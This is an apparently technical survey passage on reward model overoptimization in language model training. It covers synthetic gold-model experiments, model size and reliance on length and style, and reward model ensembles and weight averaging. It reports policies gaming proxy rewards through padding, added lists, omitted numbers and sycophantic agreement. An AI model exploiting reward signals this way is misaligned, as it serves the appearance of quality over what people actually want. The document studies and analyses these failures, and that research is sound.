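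Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow in step with log(pM), and warn that a faster increase risks overoptimization. Their theorem supports the weaker conclusion that a larger budget eventually brings no further gain. The theorem also doesn't give a budget in nats, because nobody has measured p, which represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. With M = 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 13.3 nats if p is 1 and 6.4 nats if p is 0.001.

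### What a synthetic gold model cannot show

When gold reward falls as proxy reward rises, the two reward models disagree. This is evidence of lower quality only if the gold model judges those responses correctly. Experimenters usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the difference in size simulates real conditions, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture. But the two models can still share errors. If both overrate long answers, the experiment understates the damage from optimization.

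The understatement can be large. In the Gaussian example with a length weight of 0.5, where extra length is harmful, the true limit is 10 nats. If the gold model penalizes extra length only half as strongly as people do, the measured limit is 40 nats. At that point the gold model's score has risen by 4 standard deviations, but people would see no gain.

Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real preferences. Their gold model came from the InstructGPT project, and the needlessly long answers mentioned earlier came from other experiments in that setting. This suggests, but does not prove, that the gold model also gives longer answers higher scores.

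One of their examples shows how the gold reward can rise while an answer gets worse. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 30,000, it returned a sentence describing a pothole as "a structural vulnerability", which had a gold reward of 0.55. Most people would say the second answer is worse. This is only one illustration, and averages over many prompts are much smoother.

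Raychev and colleagues' gold judge missed a different problem. It was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of the votes on held-out pairs. At the peak of one run, it rated the policy's stories far above those from the start of training, but 94% of the stories at that peak had the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect this, and neither could a person who read only one pair. The gold judge and the training judges also came from the same model family. A different, larger judge compared stories from policies trained with the two kinds of training judge. It preferred the story from the kind that the gold judge favoured in only 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

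Researchers can test what a gold model rewards. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) replaces the proxy with a formula built from features such as length, repetition and relevance to the question, and checks whether the gold reward rises with it during reinforcement learning. If optimizing a formula that mostly counts words raises the gold reward, either the gold model favors length or longer answers are better. Researchers would need human judgements to tell which.

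Synthetic experiments can also overstate the damage from optimization. The gold model is a neural network too, and a strongly optimized policy writes responses unlike those the gold model was trained on. Some of the measured decline could come from the gold model scoring unfamiliar responses too low when people would like them.

### Declines measured by people and by correct answers

Overoptimization also occurs when the judges are people rather than a synthetic gold model. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI optimized a series of policies to different degrees against a reward model for summaries, one of them to a KL distance of 250. People then compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Moderate optimization improved the policies' summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively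 with people's preferences.

Experiments on tasks with checkable answers need neither human judges nor a gold model. Gui and colleagues used public data in which four language models had each answered questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following, with 32 responses to each question. They applied 13 reward models to each of the five tasks, for 65 combinations. In 59 of these, a response with one of the four highest scores was at least as likely to be correct as an average response. The six exceptions were all in programming.

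In one of the six, correctness peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. In three others, any selection reduced correctness, and the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points less often than a random one. The reward model with the 7.6-point loss had 340 billion parameters. Gui and colleagues did not establish whether a shortcut caused these failures.

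Severe overoptimization was therefore uncommon in these tests, but best-of-32 reaches only 2.5 nats. Gui and colleagues prove that no curve measured up to a given n can rule out a later fall. Suppose a reward model's only serious errors are in the top 0.1% of its scores. The best of 32 responses falls in that range about 3% of the time, so even if every response there were wrong, average correctness would drop by at most about 3 percentage points. The best of 1,000 responses falls in that range 63% of the time.

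## Do larger reward models rely less on shortcuts?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models tolerated more optimization and had a lower coefficient β, but this doesn't show that they relied less on length or style. Later studies have measured this kind of reliance in models of several sizes. In one family, the larger reward models rely less on formatting and penalize hedging less, but are no better at ignoring padding.

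Extending the Gaussian example shows why tolerance and reliance are separate questions. Let the proxy reward be a·q + b·l + e, where a is the weight on quality and e is a harmless random error with variance s². If the gold reward is q − c·l² as before, its highest gain and the Goodhart limit are

gain = a²/(4cb²) and KL = a²(a² + b² + s²)/(8c²b⁴).

With a = 1, b = c = 0.5 and no random error, the gain peaks at 2 after 10 nats. Adding random error with variance 1 moves the peak to 18 nats but leaves its height at 2, because part of the KL distance now comes from selecting for the error. Doubling the quality weight a moves the peak to 136 nats and raises it to 8, as would halving the length weight b. The best-of-n coefficient β falls in all three cases, so a lower β does not distinguish between them. A larger reward model could give length the same bonus in points and still tolerate more optimization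 if it rewarded quality more strongly, because the effect of optimization depends on the weight on length relative to the weight on quality.

### Three sizes of model without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, examined both tolerance and reliance on length. Direct alignment algorithms skip the separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem gives

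r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt,

where β is the KL coefficient again, not Gao and colleagues' fitted one. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore put the log ratio into the loss in place of the reward and train the policy directly on the comparisons. This log ratio, multiplied by β, is called the implicit reward.

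Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained each size with three objectives and seven values of β. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the Bradley-Terry loss. IPO uses a squared loss that moves the difference in implicit reward towards a fixed margin, and SLiC uses a loss that stops increasing the difference once it is large enough. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

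Under all three objectives, win rates rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. With large budgets, most runs peaked after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model reached a much larger KL distance at the same settings and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning equation fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL distance, fitted about as well, so the results confirm the peak but don't favour that equation.

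To measure reliance on length, Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses from each policy and regressed the log ratio on the number of tokens. Length explained much more of the variation in the log ratio (a higher R²) for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and it explained more at every model size when the KL budget was small. They hypothesize that limited capacity, whether from a small network or a small KL budget, makes a model extrapolate more from simple features such as length.

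The shortcut account would predict the result for size, but R² is an imperfect measure of reliance. A log ratio is a sum over tokens, and in responses sampled from the trained policy, each token adds a non-negative amount on average. Longer responses therefore tend to have higher log ratios even if the policy has no preference for length. This effect should be stronger in a policy that has moved further. The smallest model moved furthest at the same settings, so the effect may explain part of the difference between sizes. It can't explain the higher R² at small budgets, where it should be weaker.

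The implicit reward is also part of the policy, so a larger network changes both. Gao and colleagues varied the sizes of the policy and the reward model separately, and found that the location of the peak depended on the size of the reward model but hardly at all on the size of the policy. So the implicit reward plausibly improved with size here too. The result for KL budgets is harder to apply to a separate reward model, because its weights are fixed during optimization, so its reliance on length is the same at 2 nats as at 20.

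Some overoptimization in these experiments may be unrelated to length. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training, win rates still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse. Comparisons also leave much of the policy undetermined, as they point out, and a larger model does not remove this ambiguity. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever those two are equally likely, even if the policy almost always writes the third, which nobody judged. In a small artificial task with one recorded preference, all three objectives moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

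### When larger classifiers did worse

More parameters can also strengthen a shortcut. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers to tell whether a person is blonde (CelebA), where hair colour correlates with gender, and to tell waterbirds from landbirds (Waterbirds), where the type of bird correlates with the background. They grouped images by label and spurious feature, and measured the error in the group each classifier handled worst. They trained with reweighting, which gives examples from rare groups more weight so that every group counts equally.

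For CelebA, they made a network up to 96 times wider. The narrowest version had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while the wide versions that fitted the training data perfectly had errors above 60%. For Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained a classifier on 1 to 10,000 random combinations of its features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations. Classifiers large enough to fit the training data perfectly had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. Average error improved with size on both datasets, so choosing a model by average error would have favoured the larger ones.

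Sagawa and colleagues attribute the harm to memorization. In one of their artificial datasets, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of the 3,000 examples. The core features, which reflect the label itself, are so noisy that even the best rule based on them alone misclassifies about 16% of examples. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature must therefore memorize 300 exceptions, while one that uses only the core features must memorize about 480. Training favours solutions with small weights, and each memorized example makes the weights larger, so a classifier large enough to memorize the exceptions relies on the spurious feature. A small classifier cannot memorize them, and reweighting increases the penalty for getting them wrong, so it has to use the core features instead.

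Replacing the spurious feature with noise removed the harm, as did making the groups equal in size. Discarding data to balance the groups worked surprisingly well for the same reason. A large CelebA network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all of it, and their average errors were about the same.

If this argument carries over to reward models, a model should favor length when that leaves fewer pairs to memorize than judging quality does. Singhal and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. In the WebGPT data, the shorter answer won 44% of pairs, while the reward model trained on balanced data misjudged 47% of its test pairs, so relying on length would leave fewer pairs to memorize. The figures are 40% and 38% for Stack, and 37% and 27% for RLCD, so in those datasets relying on other features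 would leave fewer. A reward model that judges quality better therefore gains less from the shortcut.

Reward model training also differs from these experiments in ways that should limit the harm. Developers rarely know all the relevant groups, so they usually can't reweight them. Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group error without reweighting was high at every model size. Some reward models are also trained on each pair only once, which gives them less opportunity to memorize it, although Verhoeven and colleagues found memorized pairs.

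### What pretraining changes

Later results for pretrained classifiers are more encouraging. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained networks of several designs without reweighting. For pretrained networks, worst-group error fell steadily with size on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18% lower worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Size made little difference on two CelebA tasks. Networks trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse as they grew.

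The two studies add different kinds of capacity. More random combinations of fixed features give a classifier more ways to memorize, but no new information about birds. A larger pretrained network may already represent the shape of a bird in a form the classifier can easily use.

The amount of pretraining data matters as well. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) reports that larger transformers, and transformers pretrained on more images, had better worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Pretraining on a larger image collection raised worst-group accuracy by 6% for one transformer, compared with 1.5% for a convolutional network. Transformers pretrained on the smaller collection did worse than comparable convolutional networks.

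Reward models start from pretrained language models, so these results are probably a better guide to them than results for networks trained from scratch. But the results come from classifiers tested on fixed examples, whereas a policy can search for the responses that gain the most reward from the shortcuts a reward model still uses. We can't infer from a lower worst-group error how much reward the policy would gain this way.

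### One family of reward models at four sizes

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison. The team trained Bradley-Terry reward models on 26 million curated pairs, starting from Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. RM-Bench tests each model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. The incorrect response has more detail or formatting in the hard pairs, and the correct one does in the easy pairs.

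Accuracy on easy and hard pairs lets us estimate the effects of content and style separately. Suppose the difference in score between the correct and incorrect response is normally distributed, content gives the correct response an average lead of m, and style adds s to that lead in easy pairs and subtracts s in hard ones. If m and s are measured in standard deviations of the score difference, accuracy is Φ(m + s) on easy pairs and Φ(m − s) on hard ones, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table gives the resulting estimates of m and s.

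| Parameters | Accuracy, hard pairs | Accuracy, easy pairs | Content lead m | Style effect s | s/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 54.8% | 90.3% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 1.7 billion | 59.7% | 93.0% | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 4 billion | 67.9% | 92.1% | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 8 billion | 70.1% | 91.9% | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The effect of style relative to content falls by almost half between the smallest model and the largest. Most of the improvement up to 1.7 billion parameters comes from better judgement of content, while later improvement comes mainly from a smaller style effect. The largest model is still 22 percentage points less accurate when style favours the wrong response. On a separate test of human preferences, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 70.6% across the four sizes.

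Fein and colleagues' tests of the smallest and largest of these models give a less uniform picture.

| Test | 0.6 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the correct answer is plain | 79.3% | 84.9% |
| Accuracy when the correct answer is padded | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Loss of accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | 30.6 points | 23.1 points |
| Accepts the user's wrong suggestion | 43.1% | 23.7% |
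| Standard deviation of accuracy across answer positions, mathematics | 17.2 points | 7.8 points |
| Correlation of score with length, RewardBench 2 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Correlation of score with length, same instruction | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Correlation of score with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's style | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The larger model did better on every row, but it was no more robust to padding. Padding lowered its accuracy by 13.9 points and the smaller model's by 11.8, and each lost about 40% of its advantage over random guessing. The pooled correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 was considerably lower for the larger model, but among responses to the same instruction the correlation was small at both sizes.

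Fein and colleagues measured each model's sycophancy only on questions it judged correctly unaided, so the questions differed and the two rates are not strictly comparable. The improvement is still large, and one would expect it from a model that is better at telling whether the user is right. Sensitivity to position improved less consistently. With the options written in a sentence instead of a lettered list, the accuracy gap between placing the correct answer first and placing it last rose from 4.4 to 7.5 points on mathematics but fell on the other three benchmarks.

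The same reward models give higher scores to elaborate responses in RM-Bench but lower scores to padded mathematics solutions in the padding test. RM-Bench varies formatting as well as length, and its longer responses contain detail that may be useful. A reward model's reliance on length therefore depends on the kind of text that makes the response longer, so there is no single reliance on length that rises or falls with model size.

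Training data and base model can matter more than size. The loss from padding and the rate of accepting wrong suggestions both varied more among the three 8-billion-parameter models that Fein and colleagues tested than between the two sizes of Skywork-Qwen.

### Larger models and reward models that reason

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended the range of sizes in *WorldPM*, training Qwen2.5 preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They used the same learning rate and batch size throughout, and no model saw a pair twice.

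Three adversarial test sets contained responses with inserted factual errors, or well-written responses that were irrelevant or incomplete. Loss on these sets fell steadily with more training data at every model size. Larger models improved on more of the benchmarks with correct answers than smaller models did. Tests of subjective preference showed no consistent improvement with scale. Wang and colleagues report that the model became more neutral towards style as it scaled up, and that this lowered its scores on tests whose judges preferred longer or richer responses.

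Scaling here includes both more comparisons and more parameters, so the finding about style does not isolate the effect of parameters. The paper suggests that reward models may be vulnerable to polished but flawed responses because they have too little training data. This seems to conflict with Geirhos and colleagues' point that more data of the same kind rarely removes a shortcut. Both can be true if the extra comparisons taught the model to notice errors, even though votes still correlated with style. On subjective tests, where scaling did not improve accuracy, relying less on style can look like lower accuracy if the judges like elaborate answers.

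Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which might help them check content instead of relying on appearance. Liu and colleagues collected published scores for one such model, J1-Llama. Its RM-Bench score rose from 73.4% with 8 billion parameters to 82.7% with 70 billion, and its accuracy on human preferences rose from 60.3% to 66.3%. These are averages, so they do not show whether the larger version relied less on style or judged content better. The Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, which gives a score without written reasoning, reached 82.6% on RM-Bench. It was trained on different data, so comparing it with J1-Llama doesn't establish whether written reasoning helps.

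A controlled test would vary only the number of parameters and measure both reliance on spurious features and the Goodhart limit. None of these studies does this for a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues measured the limit but not reliance, while the studies of Skywork and WorldPM measured sensitivity to style without a series of gold-reward curves. The Qwen base models also differ in what they learned during pretraining, as well as in the number of trainable parameters. The evidence supports using a larger pretrained model, but it doesn't show how much of the higher limit comes from lower reliance on spurious features.

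### Which errors more capacity can reduce

Of the four sources of error described earlier, the correlation between length and quality in the data is the one that greater capacity is most likely to help with, because a network that predicts quality more accurately gains less from using length as evidence. The Skywork results on RM-Bench fit this explanation, because the larger models' scores depended more on content and less on style. The padding results show that greater capacity does not reduce reliance on every spurious feature.

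The effect of size on simplicity bias is less certain, because larger models have better pretrained features and more room to memorize, which work in opposite directions. Pham and colleagues' results suggest that the better features matter at least as much as the extra room to memorize in pretrained networks under ordinary training. Finite-sample noise may even grow with capacity, and reward models built from different pretraining runs still disagree as they get larger.

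More capacity cannot remove annotators' own preference for length or structure, and it can even make a reward model reproduce that preference more exactly. Suppose half of all questions are how-to questions, and annotators choose a structured answer over an equally good plain one 80% of the time on those and 50% of the time on the rest. A reward model that cannot distinguish the two types gives structure a bonus of 0.62 points on every question. A larger model that can distinguish them gives 1.39 points on how-to questions and nothing on the rest. The larger model predicts annotators' choices better, but a policy gains more than twice as much reward from adding structure to how-to answers. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether structure makes those answers more useful.

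Gao and colleagues' experiments could not detect this problem, because a larger proxy would have scored better if it copied the gold model's preferences more exactly, including any preference for length. The larger proxies were also closer to the gold model in size. Part of the decline in β could therefore come from the proxies becoming more like the gold model, which would not help a policy satisfy people.

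## Do ensembles of reward models cancel their shared biases?

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models fine-tuned from copies of the same pretrained network, so developers can build one without a larger network. Averaging the scores reduces errors that differ between the models but doesn't remove biases they share, such as a preference for longer responses. Experiments have found that ensembles usually improve the policy, but that policies still exploit features that all the models reward.

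### How much error averaging removes

Suppose that m reward models score the same response, that each has an error with variance s², and that any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the summed error consists of m variances of s² and m(m − 1) covariances of r·s². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average error:

s² · (r + (1 − r)/m).

Adding models shrinks only the second term. The table gives the share of one model's error variance that remains.

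| Correlation r | 2 models | 5 models | 25 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 52% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 84% | 81% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 98% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses the same result as an effective number of models. If the errors of m models have a pairwise correlation of r, the models are equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. When r is 0.8, five models are equivalent to 1.19 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 1.25. The paper also proves that if the errors are normally distributed, the score of the best of n responses overstates its quality by at most √(2v·log n) on average, where v is the variance of the models' average error. This leaves out any constant offset for the prompt, which doesn't affect which response is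 chosen. Replacing one model with five lowers the bound by 55% if their errors are independent, but by only 8% if r is 0.8.

Correlation between reward models limits an ensemble's accuracy in the same way. If each model picks the better response 84% of the time, a formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives an accuracy of 99% for five independent models. If the models are correlated at r = 0.8, five of them reach 86%, and adding more never raises accuracy above 87%.

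*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembling mitigates reward hacking, under the assumption that the members are independent draws from a distribution of approximations to the true reward. Separate training runs on the same data can be independent draws and still err in the same direction. As more runs are added, their average converges to the average of all possible runs, which includes the shared bias.

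Whether averaging raises the peak in gold reward depends on which errors do harm. In the earlier Gaussian example with harmful length, a length weight of 0.5 and a harmless random error of variance 1, the gold reward peaks at 2 after 18 nats. If five such models have independent random errors, their average has the same length weight and the gold reward still peaks at 2. Although the ensemble is a better reward model, its Goodhart limit falls to 11.6 nats, because less of the policy's KL distance goes to selecting for noise.

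Suppose that each of the m members has a harmful quirk, a feature that no other member rewards. Averaging divides the weight on each quirk by m, so at the same β the policy's shift in that feature is also divided by m. Harm grows with the square of the shift, so each quirk does 1/m² as much harm, and all m quirks together do 1/m as much harm as one would at full weight. An ensemble should therefore raise the peak when its members' harmful errors differ.

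### Minimum scores and penalties for disagreement

Developers can also combine the scores more cautiously, by taking the lowest or by subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. For example, five reward models might agree about everything except length, to which they give weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The table shows the reward that four rules for combining their scores would give a response l standard deviations longer than average.

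| Rule | Reward for extra length |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50·l |
| Lowest score | 0.30·l |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.36·l |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.50·l − 0.01·l² |

Every rule still rewards extra length. Under the last rule, the reward keeps rising until a response is 25 standard deviations longer than usual. Taking the lowest score helps the most, and in the Gaussian example a length weight of 0.3 would raise the highest gain from 2 to 5.6. But this benefit comes entirely from differences between the models' length weights, so the four rules would be identical if all five models gave length a weight of 0.5.

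Disagreement between an ensemble's members can't reveal a bias that they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Adding any bonus that depends on the response, such as one for length, to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The same scores could therefore mean that long answers are better or that every member overrates them. Telling these apart requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions.

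Estimates of the correlation between members' errors can mislead too. Researchers often use a stronger judge as the standard and treat each member's difference from it as an error. Any noise in the judge's scores then enters every difference and looks like a shared bias. If the members have independent errors of variance 1 and the judge's noise also has variance 1, the estimated correlation is 0.5 when the true one is zero. Afrin and Shihab show that adding a second standard, with errors independent of the first's, removes this distortion. Conversely, if the judge shares the members' preference for length, taking the difference hides that bias.

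### Ensembles that differ only by seed

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels wrong, because human annotators often disagree. They trained five proxy models on identical data, using different random seeds for the last layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. Most of their experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion.

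They compared three ways of combining the ensemble's scores, which were taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, all three improved the final gold reward over the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. Overoptimization occurred only when the plain mean was used with noisy labels.

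Under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. A small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without notably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, the ensembles' gold reward stayed stable. Ensembles also helped at every reward model size and amount of data Coste and colleagues tried, so their gains added to those from scale. Most of the benefit came from the first four members.

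These results, the most favourable for ensembles, probably depend on the kind of error in the data. Label noise that is unrelated to length doesn't teach a reward model to prefer long answers. It does lead models to memorize mistakes, but different training runs can memorize them differently, and an ensemble reduces errors that differ between its members. Annotators who choose the longer answer when they are tired or unsure make mistakes in a consistent direction, and every member of the ensemble learns from them. The gold model may also favour length, as may the one Gao and colleagues used.

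The sample answers suggest that the ensembles reduced padding but did not remove it. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model repeated that the airport was a major hub until it reached the length limit. The policy trained with the variance penalty named the same airport without this repetition, but it added details about terminals, runways and airlines, and wrongly placed the airport 70 miles east of the city. One example can't show how common such answers are.

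*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with one network that had three final layers, and policies trained against each reached similar gold rewards. The three final layers share one internal representation, so they cannot differ in which features it makes easy to extract. If they protect a policy about as well as three complete models do, such differences probably contribute little to the benefit of a small seed ensemble.

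### Five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether more diverse ensemble members help. They pretrained T5 language models at three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). They ran pretraining five times at each size, with different starting weights and a different sample of text each time. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries of news articles that are consistent with the source.

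The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. On TL;DR, the XL models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their judgements diverged when one of them selected the responses. The table shows the gain in reward when one model chose the best of 64 summaries, as scored by that model, by other models from the same pretraining run, and by models from different runs.

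| Size | Model that chose | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| Large | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| XL | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

At the XL size, 89% of the gain remained when other models from the same pretraining run measured it, and 76% remained when models from different runs did. Some of what one group of fine-tuned models scores as quality is therefore error inherited from pretraining. The gap does not disappear with size. Two XL models from different runs chose the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for models from the same run. The 76% also includes any bias that the pretraining runs share, so it does not measure quality alone.

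Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run. The table gives the share of TL;DR posts on which the best of 64 summaries, chosen by the ensemble's mean score, beat a summary from the reference policy. The judge was T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data.

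| Size | Different pretraining seeds | Different fine-tuning seeds | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 72.1% | 70.0% | 68.5% |
| Large | 85.0% | 81.4% | 79.2% |
| XL | 90.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |

Pretraining diversity more than doubled the benefit of an ensemble at the XL size, from 2.0 to 4.7 points. Model size mattered more, since a single XL model did as well as five large models with different pretraining, which together have more parameters. On the assistant task, the best of 32 answers won 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9% of comparisons at the XL size, in the same order as in the table. Cautious rules for combining scores made little difference; they were slightly better than the mean for the smallest models on TL;DR and slightly worse for the largest.

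Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further and exposed more overoptimization. The next table gives T5-XXL's score for the final policy on the assistant task at two strengths of the KL penalty, with base-size reward models and again using the mean.

| Reward model | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Different fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Different pretraining seeds | 1.75 | 1.22 |

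Allowing a larger KL distance lowered the score in all three cases, but by far the least for the ensemble with different pretraining. With large and XL reward models, the T5-XXL scores showed no such decline for these ensembles. A real decline might not show up in these scores, because T5-XXL was trained on the same preferences. For the policies trained with XL reward models, judgments from PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, showed more overoptimization than the T5-XXL scores did.

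### Lists, longer summaries and missing numbers

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for patterns that the policies had learned, using large-size reward models with different pretraining. On the assistant task, about 8% of responses in the preference data contained lists. After reinforcement learning, lists appeared in roughly 50% of responses from the policies trained with three of the five ensemble members, and from the policy trained with the full ensemble. On TL;DR, the policy trained with the ensemble produced summaries twice as long as before, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post also doubled. On the news task, summaries became shorter and numbers quickly became rarer. The ensemble did not prevent any of these changes, because its members all rewarded them.

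Lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected responses, so the labels don't obviously explain a sixfold increase. But a very small bonus for lists would be enough to cause it. With this run's penalty coefficient of 0.05, if lists are independent of the rest of the score and start at 8%, the exact solution raises them to 50% with a bonus of only 0.05 · log 11.5, or 0.12 points. With that bonus, a response with a list beats an equally good one without it 53% of the time. A developer could easily overlook such a slight preference in the data, and averaging five ensemble members that all have the bonus leaves it at 0.12.

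The news summaries leave out numbers for a different reason. Their reward models scored only whether the source supports a summary, and a short summary without figures makes fewer claims that could be wrong. This is the omission problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. Averaging more of these models cannot fix it, because none of them measures how much a summary tells the reader. Ensembles improved results on this task only slightly, and using models with different pretraining brought almost no further benefit.

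Disagreement between ensemble members grows as a policy is optimized, but it doesn't reliably warn developers that responses have become unlike the training data. The reward models ranked summaries less consistently as training went on, and Coste and colleagues found that the variance between members grew about 2.5 times when a policy optimized their mean with noisy labels. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training distribution, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

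The five length weights above show how this happens. At l standard deviations, the average bonus for length is 0.5·l and the standard deviation between members is 0.14·l, so the ratio is the same for a slightly long response as for one longer than anything an annotator saw. The harm from length in the Gaussian example grows with l², but none of the members has data that would reveal it. Disagreement reflects differences between the training runs rather than the amount of evidence they had. Gleave and Irving, cited by Afrin and Shihab, found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

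Simplicity bias predicts this kind of shared error, and Shah and colleagues found that ensembles can fail to mitigate that bias. A new seed changes where training starts, but it doesn't make length harder to compute or less predictive of the labels.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running several reward models takes more memory and compute than running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into a single network. This works when the models start from the same pretrained network, because their weights then stay close enough to average without losing accuracy.

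Ramé and colleagues tested weight averaging on TL;DR with labels from PaLM-L, a large language model. The policy trained on an average of six reward models beat the policy trained on the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten models delayed the fall in gold reward further but did not raise its peak, perhaps because the four additional models were less accurate. PaLM-L also judged the comparisons, so any preference for length that the reward models learned from its labels would help their policies win. Weight averaging also beat score averaging, but they tried score averaging with only two models because it requires running every model.

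Ramé and colleagues' explanation for the advantage of weight averaging also shows why it should not extend to shortcuts. In a simplified model, each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs makes the feature's influence proportional to p, while averaging the models' weights makes it proportional to p². Weight averaging therefore almost removes features that only a few runs learn, such as details used to memorize wrong labels. When Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels, weight averaging reproduced fewer of the reversed labels than score averaging and was more accurate on summaries from new policies.

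Nearly every run learns a simple feature such as length. Suppose that every run learns length but only half learn some subtle sign of quality, and that both features would otherwise count equally. Averaging the runs' scores then gives length twice the influence of the subtle feature, and averaging their weights gives it four times the influence. Weight averaging could therefore increase relative reliance on a shortcut. Ramé and colleagues liken features that every run learns to causes that hold across different environments, but runs on the same data share one environment, including its spurious correlations. They acknowledge that if each member relies mainly on length, the averaged model probably will too.

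Weight averaging also rules out separate pretraining runs, the source of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, because averaging the weights of models from different runs does not produce a useful model.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, instead copy layers of a single reward model into eight "experts" each, train the experts on preference data and merge them again. With a base model of 1.1 billion parameters, the merged model generally reached higher gold rewards than seed ensembles and weight averaging when four or six experts were active for each token during training. Its gold reward still peaked and then declined. The gold model was trained on the same preferences as the proxies, so the comparison can't reveal a bias they all learned from that data.

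### A crowd of judges from different families

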